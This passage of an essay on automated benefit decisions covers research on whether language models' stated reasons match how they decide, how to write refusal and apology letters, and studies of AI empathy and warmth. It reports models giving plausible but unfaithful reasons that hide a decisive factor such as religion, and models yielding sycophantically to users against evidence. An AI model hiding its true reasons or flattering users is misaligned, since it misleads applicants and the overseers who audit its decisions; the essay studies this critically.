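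In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of loan applications that differed in one characteristic. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical ones. In one pair with the same finances, its stated reason for refusing one applicant was the debt-to-income ratio, and its stated reason for approving the other was that good credit outweighed the same ratio. It gave religion as a reason in only 12.4 percent of the pairs whose result changed with religion. The refused applicant would get a specific, believable reason about debt and could not discover what had changed the decision. Two of Google's models favoured formally written applications by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points, also mostly without mentioning the writing style. These effects are fairly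 small, and some of the altered applications may have differed in more than the intended characteristic.

The reasons a model gives can also be inaccurate when the subject is less sensitive. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had four families of models choose between options such as two drugs, each rated for efficacy, safety and two other qualities. They used each model's past choices to estimate how much weight it gave each quality, and those weights predicted 80 percent of its new choices. But the quality a model called most important matched the one indicated by the weights only 61 percent of the time. Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the estimated weights, since they mispredicted about a fifth of the choices.

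Models also struggle to name a small change that would reverse their own decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* tested seven models on simplified data about income, house prices and heart disease. On the income data, 97 percent of the changes they suggested reversed the decision, but when the researchers asked for the smallest change, only 36 percent did. Without that request, the suggested changes could be far larger than needed. When asked how a house would have to differ for it to predict a price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house in the data, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46 percent of cases. Similarly, telling Marek he would have got the loan if he had earned a million would not tell him how much more he needed to earn.

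Other results are more favourable. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one decision helps someone predict its next one. Each of 18 models judged a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted what it would say about a similar patient, with and without seeing the explanation. The measure was

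(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it).

For example, an explanation that raised accuracy from 70 to 79 percent would have provided 30 percent of the possible improvement. The actual results ranged from 11 to 37 percent. Models' own explanations helped more than those written by other models, including stronger ones, which suggests that models have some information about how they decide.

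However, between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one test, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men.

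Training can make models' reports of how they decide more accurate. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of GPT-4o to choose between things like flats and holidays, using random weights for the options' features that the models never saw written down. The weights the models reported had a correlation of about 0.5 with the ones they were using, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlation to about 0.75, which still leaves about 44 percent of the variation in the weights unaccounted for.

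Newer models may not have solved this. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* found that with each doubling of a model's size, its suggested edits changed its own answer 12 percentage points more often. But Mayne and colleagues saw no clear benefit from size among commercial models, and most of these studies tested models that are now at least a year old.

Explanations of this quality could still help an auditor, who reads thousands of them and can test any suspicious pattern. They are much less suitable for a letter to one person. If 7 percent of explanations were seriously misleading, an agency that sent 100,000 letters would seriously mislead 7,000 people.

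An agency that does let a language model decide should at least test the reasons the model gives. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests. In the first, the agency changes the fact the model named and checks whether the decision changes. In the second, it keeps that fact, removes the other information that could vary, and checks whether the decision stays the same. The agency needs both tests because, with only the first, it would wrongly reject the true explanation in the housing case, where changing the family's assets alone makes no difference while the family owns the home.

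The agency also has to store the original decision before it asks the model for reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that asking a model to explain its decision may influence what it decides, so if the agency runs the model again to get reasons, the explanation could be for a different decision from the one the person received.

### Building the letter from the decision

The safer arrangement is to work out the reasons from whatever made the decision, and use the language model only for the wording.

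The agency first has to save the exact data and the version of the rules behind each decision, since it can't run the decision again without them. If the rules are fixed, it should check every one. Many programs stop at the first rule that fails because it is quicker, so their records contain only one reason. The software can then search for the smallest set of changes that would lead to approval. For the housing family, this gives two reasons and one set of changes that covers both.

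With a score, the agency needs one list of facts that the person could change and another that they should check. Marek's letter could say:

> You scored 38 and needed 40. We used an income of 24,000, from your application, and one missed payment in March 2026, reported by your bank. We would have approved the loan without the missed payment, or with it if your income had been 25,000. If the missed payment is a mistake, you can tell us and we will look at your application again.

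This uses both counterfactuals from the table, each for a different purpose. It puts the possible mistake first so that Marek checks his record before he starts looking for extra work.

The language model's instructions should list every reason and require the model to explain each one, add nothing, and keep every number and date. Even then, the weakest of the three models in the table fell short in 13 percent of cases, so another program should confirm that every reason appears in the letter. An agency with only a dozen possible reasons could avoid the problem by having staff write a paragraph for each and using software to assemble them. The letters would be a little stiff, but their content would be much easier to check.

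Before sending the letter, the agency should test it by following its advice. A program or staff member, given only the letter, makes the suggested changes to a copy of the case and runs the decision software again. If the housing letter mentions only assets, the tester enters $95,000 and gets another refusal, so the agency holds the letter back. A program can test every letter, and staff can repeat the test on a sample to catch advice that a program can process but a person can't understand.

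Staff should also think about what would happen if someone followed the advice. The family might sell its home and find that the proceeds put its assets back over the limit. A program that changes "owns a home" from yes to no without updating the family's assets would miss this. The letter might then have to tell the family to speak to an adviser before selling anything.

The same test can show when a letter promises something the system doesn't do. The better letter to Denise tells her to send the form late and explain why. A tester would enter a form dated 10 April with pneumonia as the reason. If the software still doesn't restart the payment because nobody has changed the deadline rule, the agency has to fix the rule or route late forms to someone who can override it.

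## Acknowledging distress in letters and messages

The better letter to Denise contains no sympathy. An agency that wants to add some should first work out which parts of her distress it caused. Here, the agency is responsible for the sudden loss of her rent money and for a helpline that couldn't help her, but not for her pneumonia. "We are sorry to hear that you have been unwell" would acknowledge only the pneumonia.

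### Remove the cause first

Public Policy Design's *Distress and design* (2023), a post on a UK government blog, describes an elderly person who was about to catch a Eurostar train but couldn't get to their tickets because their phone was locked. They kept repeating "I'm so stupid" and mixed up several passwords, which made the problem worse. The recovery process did not calm them or offer a simple way to fix the problem. Distress caused by a system can therefore make people worse at using it. The post has no data on how often this happens, but it seems likely to affect people who fill in forms while ill or short of money.

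A gentler error message might have helped a little, but a way to get the tickets without the password would have helped much more. *Five things we've learned from researching the GOV.UK account* (2020), which describes research for a single account for British government services, takes a similar view. People forget passwords partly because each service has its own, so the team saw value in giving them fewer to remember.

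An agency can do the same by listing every apology in its own letter templates and recorded messages, and asking whether it could stop doing what it apologises for. If a template includes "We are sorry to ask for this document again", someone should find out why the agency keeps losing it. In Denise's case, a text message before the payment stopped would have prevented most of the distress.

The blog post also suggests why agencies miss these problems. People can't take their benefit claim to a competitor, and staff rarely see the shame or irritation of those who eventually get through the process. Services also tend to take the most care at first contact. Denise's agency may train staff to be gentle with new claimants, then send the same people a fifty-word letter two years later.

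### A pay cut announced in two ways

When a person doesn't qualify, the agency can't remove the cause of their distress, but it can still choose how to give them the news. A study of a pay cut suggests that this can matter a good deal.

Greenberg (1990), in *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, studied three factories in the American Midwest owned by the same company. After losing two large contracts, the company cut pay at two of the factories by 15 percent for ten weeks to avoid layoffs. Greenberg randomly chose which of the two would get the fuller announcement.

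At Plant A, the company president held a 90-minute meeting about the pay cut. The president said that it would save jobs and apply to everyone, showed cash-flow charts, and spent about an hour answering questions, expressing regret in each answer. At Plant B, a vice president took 15 minutes to announce the cut and mention the lost contracts, expressed no regret, and offered to answer one or two questions before catching a plane. Pay at Plant C stayed the same.

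Every week, headquarters staff who didn't know the study's hypotheses calculated how much of each factory's stock was missing for no known reason.

| | Plant A | Plant B | Plant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Cut by 15% | Cut by 15% | Unchanged |
| Announcement | 90 minutes, with reasons and regret | 15 minutes, with little of either | None |
| Stock missing during the cut | 5.7% | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| Resignations during the cut | 1 | 12 | 0 |

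If Plant C shows what would have happened without a pay cut, theft was 5.2 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been at Plant B and 2.0 points higher at Plant A. Plant A, where workers heard the fuller announcement, therefore had about 60 percent less extra theft. Both groups lost the same share of their pay, but workers at Plant B came to see their pay as much less fair, while those at Plant A hardly changed their view.

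However, each announcement was given at only one factory, so some local difference could explain part of the result. The meetings also differed in length, speaker, the information given and the regret expressed, and Greenberg acknowledged that the study couldn't separate the effects of these differences. A 90-minute meeting with 64 workers takes up 96 hours of working time, although Greenberg called explaining the cut "totally free".

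An agency also can't get the same effect by copying the president's words. When the president told workers that "it really hurts me to do this", they could judge whether to believe it because they could ask questions and knew the president was taking the same cut. Someone reading an automated letter has neither way of judging whether the words are sincere.

*Using Socially Fair Treatment to Promote Acceptance of a Work-Site Smoking Ban* (Greenberg, 1994) tested different announcements of a smoking ban on 732 clerical workers, separately varying how fully they explained the ban and how much concern they showed for the people affected. Fuller explanation and greater concern each made workers more willing to accept the ban, and combining them helped even more. Heavy smokers were still the least willing, but their acceptance increased the most when the announcement combined both. The wording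 made no difference to non-smokers' acceptance.

This suggests that letters telling people they are losing something need the most care. But the workers answered the questions straight after the announcement, so their goodwill may not have lasted. The evidence for the explanation itself is broader. *To justify or excuse* (2003), which combined results from 54 samples, found that explanations strongly affected how fair people thought a decision was and how they responded to it.

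### Telling people it isn't their fault

An agency can also acknowledge distress without expressing regret. Some people don't claim help because they are ashamed of needing it, and a letter can address that shame.

Lasky-Fink and Linos (2022), in *It's Not Your Fault*, tested this in two American cities that had emergency money for tenants during the Covid-19 pandemic. Austin emailed 54,544 residents. Half got plain information about the help available, and the other half got the same information plus a statement that struggling to pay rent was no one's fault and that many residents might need help. In Denver, the researchers randomly assigned 62,529 households to get a plain postcard, one with a similar added statement, or nothing.

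| What people did | Plain information | With the extra wording | Relative increase | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked a link in the email (Austin) | 2.2% | 3.0% | 36% | Yes |
| Requested an application (Denver) | 1.38% | 1.63% | 18% | No |
| Submitted an application (Denver) | 0.66% | 0.73% | 11% | No |

The 36 percent increase is therefore in clicks, and the researchers couldn't see how many of the people in Austin who clicked went on to apply.

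Published summaries of the Denver experiment give different figures because they measure different steps. The summary in the 2022 paper says the wording increased completed applications by about 11 percent, while *Improving delivery of the social safety net* (Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2023) reports an increase of about 18 percent in application requests. Tenants had to request a form before they could submit one. The 18 percent figure covers only 25,229 households because just one of the three organisations handling applications had tracked requests properly.

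Neither summary mentions that the increase in Denver could be due to chance. The extra wording was associated with 7 more submitted applications per 10,000 households, but the plausible range runs from 7 fewer to 21 more. The plain postcard had a clearer effect, raising requests by 52 percent compared with sending nothing. An agency with time for only one improvement should make sure people know what help exists and how to get it.

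In later online tests, the wording reduced people's shame about needing help, but readers rated the postcard 0.18 points less credible on a five-point scale. *Improving Delivery of the Social Safety Net* (Lasky-Fink, Linos and Margolis, 2024) reports no change in credibility. The drop was of borderline statistical significance, which may be why the two accounts differ.

The design of a programme can also affect how people see those who use it. *Stigma and the Social Safety Net* (Lasky-Fink, Linos and Wallace, 2026) found that wider eligibility reduced stigma but simpler access increased it. This is a drawback of removing obstacles, but hardly a reason to keep them.

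Denise's agency couldn't copy the Austin wording unchanged, because on 1 April it doesn't know why her form is missing, so "it's not your fault" would be a guess. It could write "Many people miss this deadline because they are ill", if its records show this. The Universal Credit notice that told people they were "in a minority" suggested the opposite, that almost everyone else had avoided the problem.

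### When sorry makes a refusal worse

An apology meant to soften a refusal may make it more hurtful. In *When Saying Sorry May Not Help*, Freedman, Burgoon and colleagues (2017) asked 1,096 people to write a good way of saying no, for example to a colleague who wanted to join a lunch group. About 39 percent of the refusals included an apology, and raters found these somewhat more hurtful on average than the others. But the writers chose whether to apologise, so their refusals may have differed in other ways too.

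The next experiments controlled the wording. A stranger who was secretly helping the researchers told each participant, "No. I don't want to work with you", and added "I'm sorry" for some. Participants then decided how much hot sauce the stranger, who disliked spicy food, would have to eat. Those who had heard the apology served an average of 5.8 grams, compared with 3.2 grams from the others. In a repeat, the averages were 9.1 grams with the apology and 5.8 grams without it. The difference in the repeat could have been due to chance, but the combined result was statistically clear.

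In a final study, people watched a video of someone refusing to share a flat again. Those whose video included an apology thought the rejected flatmate would feel more pressure to express forgiveness but wouldn't feel any more forgiving. They didn't expect the flatmate to feel more hurt, so the evidence that apologies hurt is mixed.

It also seems to conflict with the smoking study, in which showing concern made people more willing to accept bad news. Freedman and colleagues suggest that people may see a rejection as deliberate, and earlier research found that apologies for deliberate harm can backfire. The factory president had also explained why the company had no better option, while the stranger in the hot sauce experiments gave no reason. An agency's refusal is less personal than either, but saying "we are sorry that we have to refuse you" still seems a poor substitute for giving a reason.

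### Apologising for a mistake

An agency that has made a mistake has something specific to apologise for. *Apology within moral dialectic* describes how legal research distinguishes a partial apology, which expresses sympathy, from a full apology, which also accepts responsibility. Jennifer Robbennolt, a law professor, asked more than 550 people how they would respond to apologies in an imagined injury claim. According to the Illinois News Bureau, apologies generally reduced how much money people demanded, and accepting fault had more effect than sympathy alone.

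Robbennolt (2024), in *Apologies and Law*, explains that a good apology names the wrong and the harm, accepts responsibility and expresses regret. It may also come with compensation or a promise to change. Poor apologies add an excuse ("I'm sorry, but"), set a condition ("I am sorry, if") or shift the blame to the recipient ("I'm sorry that you are having a problem"). "We are sorry if you feel that our service fell short" both sets a condition and shifts the blame.

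The agency's lawyers may worry that admitting fault will encourage people to sue. Robbennolt reports that case studies of hospitals that disclose errors, apologise and offer compensation have tended to find that claims stay the same or fall, although rigorous evaluation is still at an early stage. Many American states tried to reduce the risk by preventing courts from treating apologies as evidence of fault. The number with such laws rose from 2 to 38 between 1999 and 2011, but *Why do apology laws fail* (2021) cites evidence that lawsuits increased as a result. It uses a mathematical model to argue that the laws encourage insincere apologies and so may make people less likely to settle.

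Software can print an apology on every letter at almost no cost, so readers have little reason to think it sincere. Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward An Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, tested apologies on 1.5 million Uber customers whose rides had been late. The most effective apology came with a coupon for a future trip. Some apologies were worse than sending nothing, particularly when the company repeated them. Losing an income is much more serious than a late ride, but benefit claimants would presumably also prefer the money to another apology.

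### Rules for the wording

These findings suggest that the agency should name the specific hardship, admit any fault, pair the acknowledgement with an action, and not claim to have feelings. None of the studies tested these four rules together on a benefit letter.

Suppose Denise rings on 9 April and explains about the hospital and her rent. The agency restarts her benefit and has its software confirm this in writing. A bad letter might include this sentence:

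> We understand that this must be a very difficult time for you and apologise for any inconvenience caused.

A better one would say:

> You told us that you were in hospital from 19 March and that your rent is due on 15 April. We should have asked why your form was late before we stopped your money, and we apologise for not doing so. We will pay the £420 into your account by 14 April.

Denise can see from the second version that the agency recorded what she said, knows what it did wrong and will pay her before her rent is due. This version makes no claim about anyone's emotions. An organisation can apologise, in the sense of accepting responsibility, even if nobody there feels sad. Readers may still react differently if they know that software wrote the words.

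Someone has to decide whether the agency was at fault before the software writes the letter. If staff had texted Denise twice and left a message with her sister, "we should have asked" would be false, and the letter should contain only the facts and the payment. But the agency can't avoid blame by pointing to its software. Robbennolt recounts that the Dutch government and high court apologised after the tax authority, using an algorithm, wrongly accused parents of fraud and told them to repay childcare benefits.

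The letter of 1 April can't acknowledge as much because the agency doesn't yet know about the hospital. But the agency knows that Denise is about to miss a payment, so it could add, "If you cannot pay for rent or food without this money, ring 555 0142 and we can pay you part of it while we wait for your form." This mentions a likely hardship without assuming she faces it. If the agency can't make part payments, it has to leave the sentence out.

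Naming a hardship can also reveal it to other people. A relative may open the letter, and a text message may appear on the screen of a locked phone. If a hospital stay made someone's form late, the text could say only, "We have accepted your reason for the late form," and a letter or private account could mention the stay.

### How acknowledgement fails

The most common failure is probably the stock phrase. Staff can identify one by checking whether it would fit equally well in a letter about a completely different problem. "We appreciate that this may be disappointing" would suit someone who lost a parking permit as well as it suits Denise, so it can't show either of them that anyone considered their case. Repetition makes it worse, and someone with a long-running claim may see it a dozen times.

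Sympathy can do more damage when it comes before a refusal that the agency doesn't explain. Suppose Denise doesn't ring, sends her form in June and gets this reply:

> Thank you for telling us about your stay in hospital. We were sorry to hear about it and hope you are recovering well. Unfortunately, we cannot change our decision.

For two sentences, she has reason to think the agency has accepted her explanation. Then she learns that it hasn't, and the letter doesn't say why. Freedman and colleagues mention similar research on letters to rejected job applicants. Writers once learned to open with something positive, but applicants were more upset when the rejection then took them by surprise. The agency would do better to write:

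> We have not restarted your benefit. Your stay in hospital explains the delay until 9 April, when you came home, but we did not get your form until 20 June. If something else delayed you after 9 April, tell us and we will look at your case again.

This version has no sympathetic phrase, but it shows Denise much more clearly both that the agency considered her illness and what she could still tell it. If people who get the first version keep ringing to ask whether their benefit has been restored, its opening is misleading them.

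Guessing how the recipient feels creates another problem. "We know how worried you must be" may reach someone who is furious, or someone who has found a job and no longer needs the money. A wrong guess suggests that nobody looked at the case. A correct guess can be worse if software inferred it from private messages, since few people would want to read in a benefit letter that they seem depressed. The agency can safely mention what the person has told it and ask whether they need help.

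A language model told to "make this letter more empathetic" may well make all of these mistakes at once. The instructions should instead list the hardships the person has reported, any fault the agency has accepted and the action it has approved, and allow the model to acknowledge nothing else. If the list is empty, the letter should contain no acknowledgement.

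## Whether acknowledgement counts when it comes from a machine

Software wrote the better reply to Denise, which apologised for stopping her money without first asking why her form was late. She may not care, as long as the £420 arrives before her rent is due. Or she may feel a little insulted that nobody at the agency could spare two minutes to write to her.

### The case that it can't count

The psychologist Anat Perry argued in 2023 that AI will never convey the essence of human empathy, partly because empathy takes a machine no effort. A caseworker has limited time and patience, so when he gives some to Denise he shows her that she matters, which words from software can't do. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes this effort as a signal of the recipient's importance.

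In a related 2022 argument about healthcare, Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather distinguished recognising that someone is sad from sharing the sadness. They think a machine can't share it because it has no emotions, and they call this an obstacle in principle, meaning that a better model wouldn't remove it. This also matters in practice because a doctor's emotional response can draw attention to something the patient hasn't said.

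Critics can add that nobody can hold a machine to its words, because it has no conscience to appeal to. If a caseworker tells Denise he is sorry and then stops her money again for the same reason, she can accuse him of not having meant it, and he may well be embarrassed.

These arguments also rule out much human acknowledgement. A caseworker who pastes a sympathetic paragraph into a letter to Denise has made almost no effort and may have felt nothing. Perry could reply that such letters never counted either, but then an agency can't meet the objection just by having staff send them.

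### The case that it can

Michael Inzlicht and three colleagues took the opposite side in a 2024 article, *In praise of empathic AI*. They argue that whether the recipient feels comforted and cared for matters more than whether the sender feels anything. People often avoid empathy because it is tiring, whereas software can word its reply to the sixtieth claimant as carefully as its reply to the first, at any hour. Lipsky's examples of officials who were harder on disrespectful people make this argument more persuasive in a benefit office, where many callers are frightened or angry.

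The argument works best when the sender only wants to comfort someone. A benefit agency also wants fewer complaints, and a warm letter or a reassuring explanation could discourage Denise from challenging a wrong decision. If the agency judges its letters by their effect on her, it has to count whether she got what she was owed as well as how she felt.

### Words that commit the agency

A middle view is that the words belong to the agency, whoever or whatever typed them. The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out in the 1950s that people do some things, such as promising and apologising, by saying them. Someone who promises insincerely has still made a promise. Similarly, "We will pay the £420 into your account by 14 April" can commit the agency even though the software that wrote it can't intend to pay anyone.

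In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, had asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It wrongly answered that Moffatt could pay full price and claim the reduction afterwards. The airline refused the claim and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages. The dispute was about wrong information rather than an apology, but an agency would find it equally hard to disown an automated apology it had sent.

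On this view, the apology to Denise counts if someone with authority has accepted the fault and approved the payment before the software writes to her, and if she can enforce the promise. It wouldn't count if the agency left its rule unchanged and the software stopped the next claimant's money in the same way.

The middle view is less useful when the agency did nothing wrong and can do little to help. If Denise's sister died, the agency could extend a deadline, and software could tell Denise about the extension. But condolences don't commit the agency to anything. Any value they have probably comes from somebody having thought about her, so a member of staff should write them or the agency should leave them out.

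### Ratings and choices

In 2024, Yin, Jia and Wakslak published an early experiment on how people react to sympathy from AI. Participants described a difficult situation of their own and received a reply written by either a person or Microsoft's Bing Chat. The researchers labelled replies as human or AI regardless of who wrote them, so some participants believed an AI reply was human, or the reverse. AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but participants gave lower ratings when the reply was labelled as AI.

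In most later studies, people also liked the AI's text. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites two reviews, one in which all 19 measured effects favoured AI and another in which 13 of 15 studies did. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), readers preferred AI replies even to those of trained crisis responders. In separate experiments, they also preferred AI replies when they knew which ones AI had written.

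Earlier researchers had mostly assigned people a reply without asking whom they wanted to hear from. Wenger and colleagues let participants choose, and told them truthfully who would write the reply. In the first three of their four studies, participants imagined situations such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died. In the fourth, they described events from their own lives and later received a reply written for them.

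| Study | Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Chose a human | AI's lead in ratings (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 195 | Selected good writers and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.21 |
| 4 | 148 | Members of the public, replying to a real event | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The ratings in the last column are for overall quality in the first study and for feeling heard in the others. People generally preferred a human in every study, although about a quarter of those in the first and fourth studies chose AI most of the time. AI replies nevertheless received higher ratings than human ones. People rated only replies from the source they had picked, so the AI ratings may be higher because people picked AI for situations that suited it.

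Perry's point about effort partly held up. People felt more heard when they thought the writer had tried harder, but they also thought the AI had tried harder than the humans. Some may have answered as if the AI were a person, since the question makes little sense otherwise. The result still suggests that readers judge effort largely from the words themselves, and a hurried human reply doesn't show much effort.

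### How much the AI label matters

In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) looked for the penalty that Yin and colleagues had found. They used the 50 pieces of relationship advice by people and the 50 by GPT-4 that had seemed most human to earlier readers. In their first experiment, 641 people rated the advice with a human label, an AI label or no label. The AI's advice scored higher on overall quality, and the label made no statistically clear difference.

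However, 288 of the 931 people who started that experiment couldn't correctly recall what they had been told about the author. The researchers excluded them, but those who remained may not have paid much attention to the label either. A second experiment with 500 people repeated the label on every page, and this time a penalty appeared.

| Second experiment, 5-point scale | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
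| Overall quality, by who wrote the text | 3.46 | 4.05 |
| Overall quality, by what the label said | 3.91 | 3.60 |
| Emotional empathy, by what the label said | 3.41 | 3.08 |

The AI's text scored about 0.6 points higher in overall quality, and the AI label lowered the score by about 0.3. The AI's text did better on every measure except emotional empathy, meaning whether the author seemed to share the person's feelings. This fits Montemayor's distinction quite well, although the experiment can only show what readers perceived.

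All these experiments concern advice or support from someone with no power over the recipient. Hardly any research tests a sympathetic message from the organisation that has just refused the person something. Denise might mind an AI author much more because the agency's software also stopped her money, or less because she was never seeking friendship from the agency. We can't infer which from a 0.3-point penalty for advice about a break-up.

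### Less fear of being judged

People may sometimes be better off believing that no human is involved. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) asked 600 American workers to imagine arriving late at a bookstore job after a traffic jam and played them a recording of a rude supervisor. Participants then wrote about how they felt and heard a recorded message of support. Everyone heard the same message, but half thought it came from a coworker and half from AI.

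Participants who thought the support came from AI worried less about what the supporter thought of them than those who thought it came from a person, scoring 3.00 against 3.45 on a five-point scale. Their anxiety was also lower, at 3.19 against 3.73. A second study of 1,099 people found the same pattern when the human was a stranger on a support line, so embarrassment in front of a colleague doesn't fully explain the result. In a third study, 448 people talked to either a person or an AI about a real unpleasant encounter. The AI group again felt less judged, and felt better afterwards.

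Many claimants are ashamed of needing help, and Denise might find it easier to tell software than a person that she can't pay her rent. But the experiments involved minor slights, and the AI had no influence over anyone's job. People were less afraid because they didn't expect the AI to care what they had done. At a benefit agency, a message to the chatbot may go into a file that a caseworker later reads, or into a model that scores claims. Denise would then have good reason to be careful, and the agency should tell her who will see what she writes before encouraging her to confide in the software.

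### A pattern that people like

To examine what AI replies contain, Gueorguieva and colleagues divided sympathetic writing into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing what the person said, telling them their feelings are normal, asking a question or offering help. They then marked where each appeared in hundreds of replies to people seeking support on Reddit.

Nearly all the AI replies followed the same order, while human replies varied more. The AI replies began by paraphrasing the problem and calling the person's feelings understandable, sometimes added encouragement, and then gave advice and information. One version of this template fitted 83 to 90 percent of the AI replies in one sample and 60 to 83 percent in another. Where it fitted, it accounted for most of the reply.

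A reply to Denise on this pattern might be: "It sounds as though coming home to that letter was a real shock, and anyone would be worried. It may help to speak to your landlord early and keep copies of your hospital papers." The reply is pleasant and relevant, but it leaves her without money. In the first sample, between 1 and 11 percent of the models' replies asked a question, and offers of help were also rare. A benefit agency's replies most need questions and offers of help, because the agency can find out what happened and restart the payment.

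The template sets only the order of a reply, so a reply can follow it and still be specific. Wenger and colleagues' participants read several AI replies in one sitting and still rated them above the human ones. But a claim may last for years, and the evidence on repeated company apologies suggests that a well-liked pattern could become less welcome with repetition. The agency can reduce this risk by instructing the model to begin with the decision or the action.

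### Whether warmth makes models less accurate

Suppose Denise writes to the agency's chatbot, "I've got three months to ask for a review, haven't I? I can't face it now." The chatbot should tell her that the deadline is 1 May and offer to send a request for her today. Telling her that this is completely understandable and she should take her time would sound kinder, but it could lead her to miss the deadline.

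Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether warmth makes mistakes like this more likely (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, 2026). Sycophancy here means agreeing with the user's beliefs, whether or not they are true. They took 1,617 real conversations with a chatbot, had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style without changing the content, and trained five models on the results. They then asked the original and warm versions of each model factual and medical questions with known answers.

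| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

If 1,000 sad claimants each asked a question, an 11.9-point rise in the error rate would mean about 119 more wrong answers. To check whether training in general caused the errors, the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models stayed about as accurate as before or improved. An agency is more likely to tell a model to be warm than to retrain it, and telling it had a smaller and less consistent effect.

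Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the explanation. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, including a neutral version that kept the chatbot's original replies. The models often got worse after neutral training too. On school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 39 to 25 percent correct after neutral training but rose to 41 percent after warm training. On a test of common misconceptions, it fell from 74 to 65 percent after either kind of training. They conclude that most of the damage came from training on conversations unlike the test questions.

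The two controls gave different results, since cold training did no such damage in the earlier study. This may be because GPT-4o had rewritten the cold replies, while the neutral ones came straight from an older chatbot and may have been worse examples. Warm training also left two of the three small models worse at recalling facts than neutral training did. Warmth doesn't seem to make errors inevitable, but an agency can't assume that changing the tone won't affect the answers.

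Emotional questions can also cause problems in a model that hasn't been trained to be warm. When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to ordinary questions, the original Llama model's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43 to 29 percent, and it sometimes directed people to crisis support instead of answering. Someone who says she is desperate and asks when her payment will arrive needs to be told the date, and may also need a crisis line.

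#### What current models do

The models in both studies are small or dated. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight newer models in conversations with a simulated user who repeated requests, cited personal experience or pushed back. An automated judge scored the models separately on giving way to the user against the evidence and on failing to respond properly to the user's feelings and choices.

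Here are the results for two of the models under three sets of instructions:

| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash gave way | Gemini 3.8 Flash mishandled feelings | GPT-6 Astra gave way | GPT-6 Astra mishandled feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Put accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Be accurate and acknowledge feelings | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

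Telling a model to put accuracy first made its replies much firmer but often colder. The third set of instructions avoided most of that coldness, though the replies weren't quite as firm. The researchers wrote it to suit their own scoring rules, so it may do less well elsewhere. The scenarios were also deliberately difficult, so an agency shouldn't expect the same percentages from ordinary enquiries.

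Of the failures the judge cited, 94 percent came after the model's first reply, so a single letter written from a list of approved facts is safer than a long chat. If the agency does offer a chat, software should insert dates and amounts directly from Denise's record, so that the model can word its replies kindly without being able to change the 1 May date.

### What developers tell their models

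Anthropic and OpenAI both ask for kindness and honesty in their published guidelines for models. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models allows them to choose what to emphasise out of compassion, but not to mislead people or tell white lies. Claude can provide emotional support to someone who relies on it for that, and should also help that person find other support in their life.

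Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should give distressed people space to feel heard, and answer with empathy and honesty without trying to fix them. If someone may be in danger, the model should encourage them to seek help and suggest where to find it. In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance on acknowledging feelings without reinforcing false or harmful beliefs.

A business that uses Claude can restrict its topics and set its tone, but Anthropic keeps some protections in place whatever the business wants. Claude should tell people what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and give basic safety information when a life is at risk. It also shouldn't deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asks. OpenAI also lets businesses customise its models, but not override its highest-level rules.

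At Denise's agency, a chatbot set up only to help with forms should therefore still tell her that it can't restart her payment. It can refer her to the Reviews Team, which can, only if the agency has given it the team's number. The guidelines also cover conversations in much more detail than letters. A model that writes a single letter from five facts can't ask Denise how she is, and those facts may not show that she is distressed.

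Publishing a guideline also doesn't ensure that models follow it. Under ordinary instructions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave way in more than a quarter of Pulipaka and colleagues' conversations.

### Saying that software wrote it

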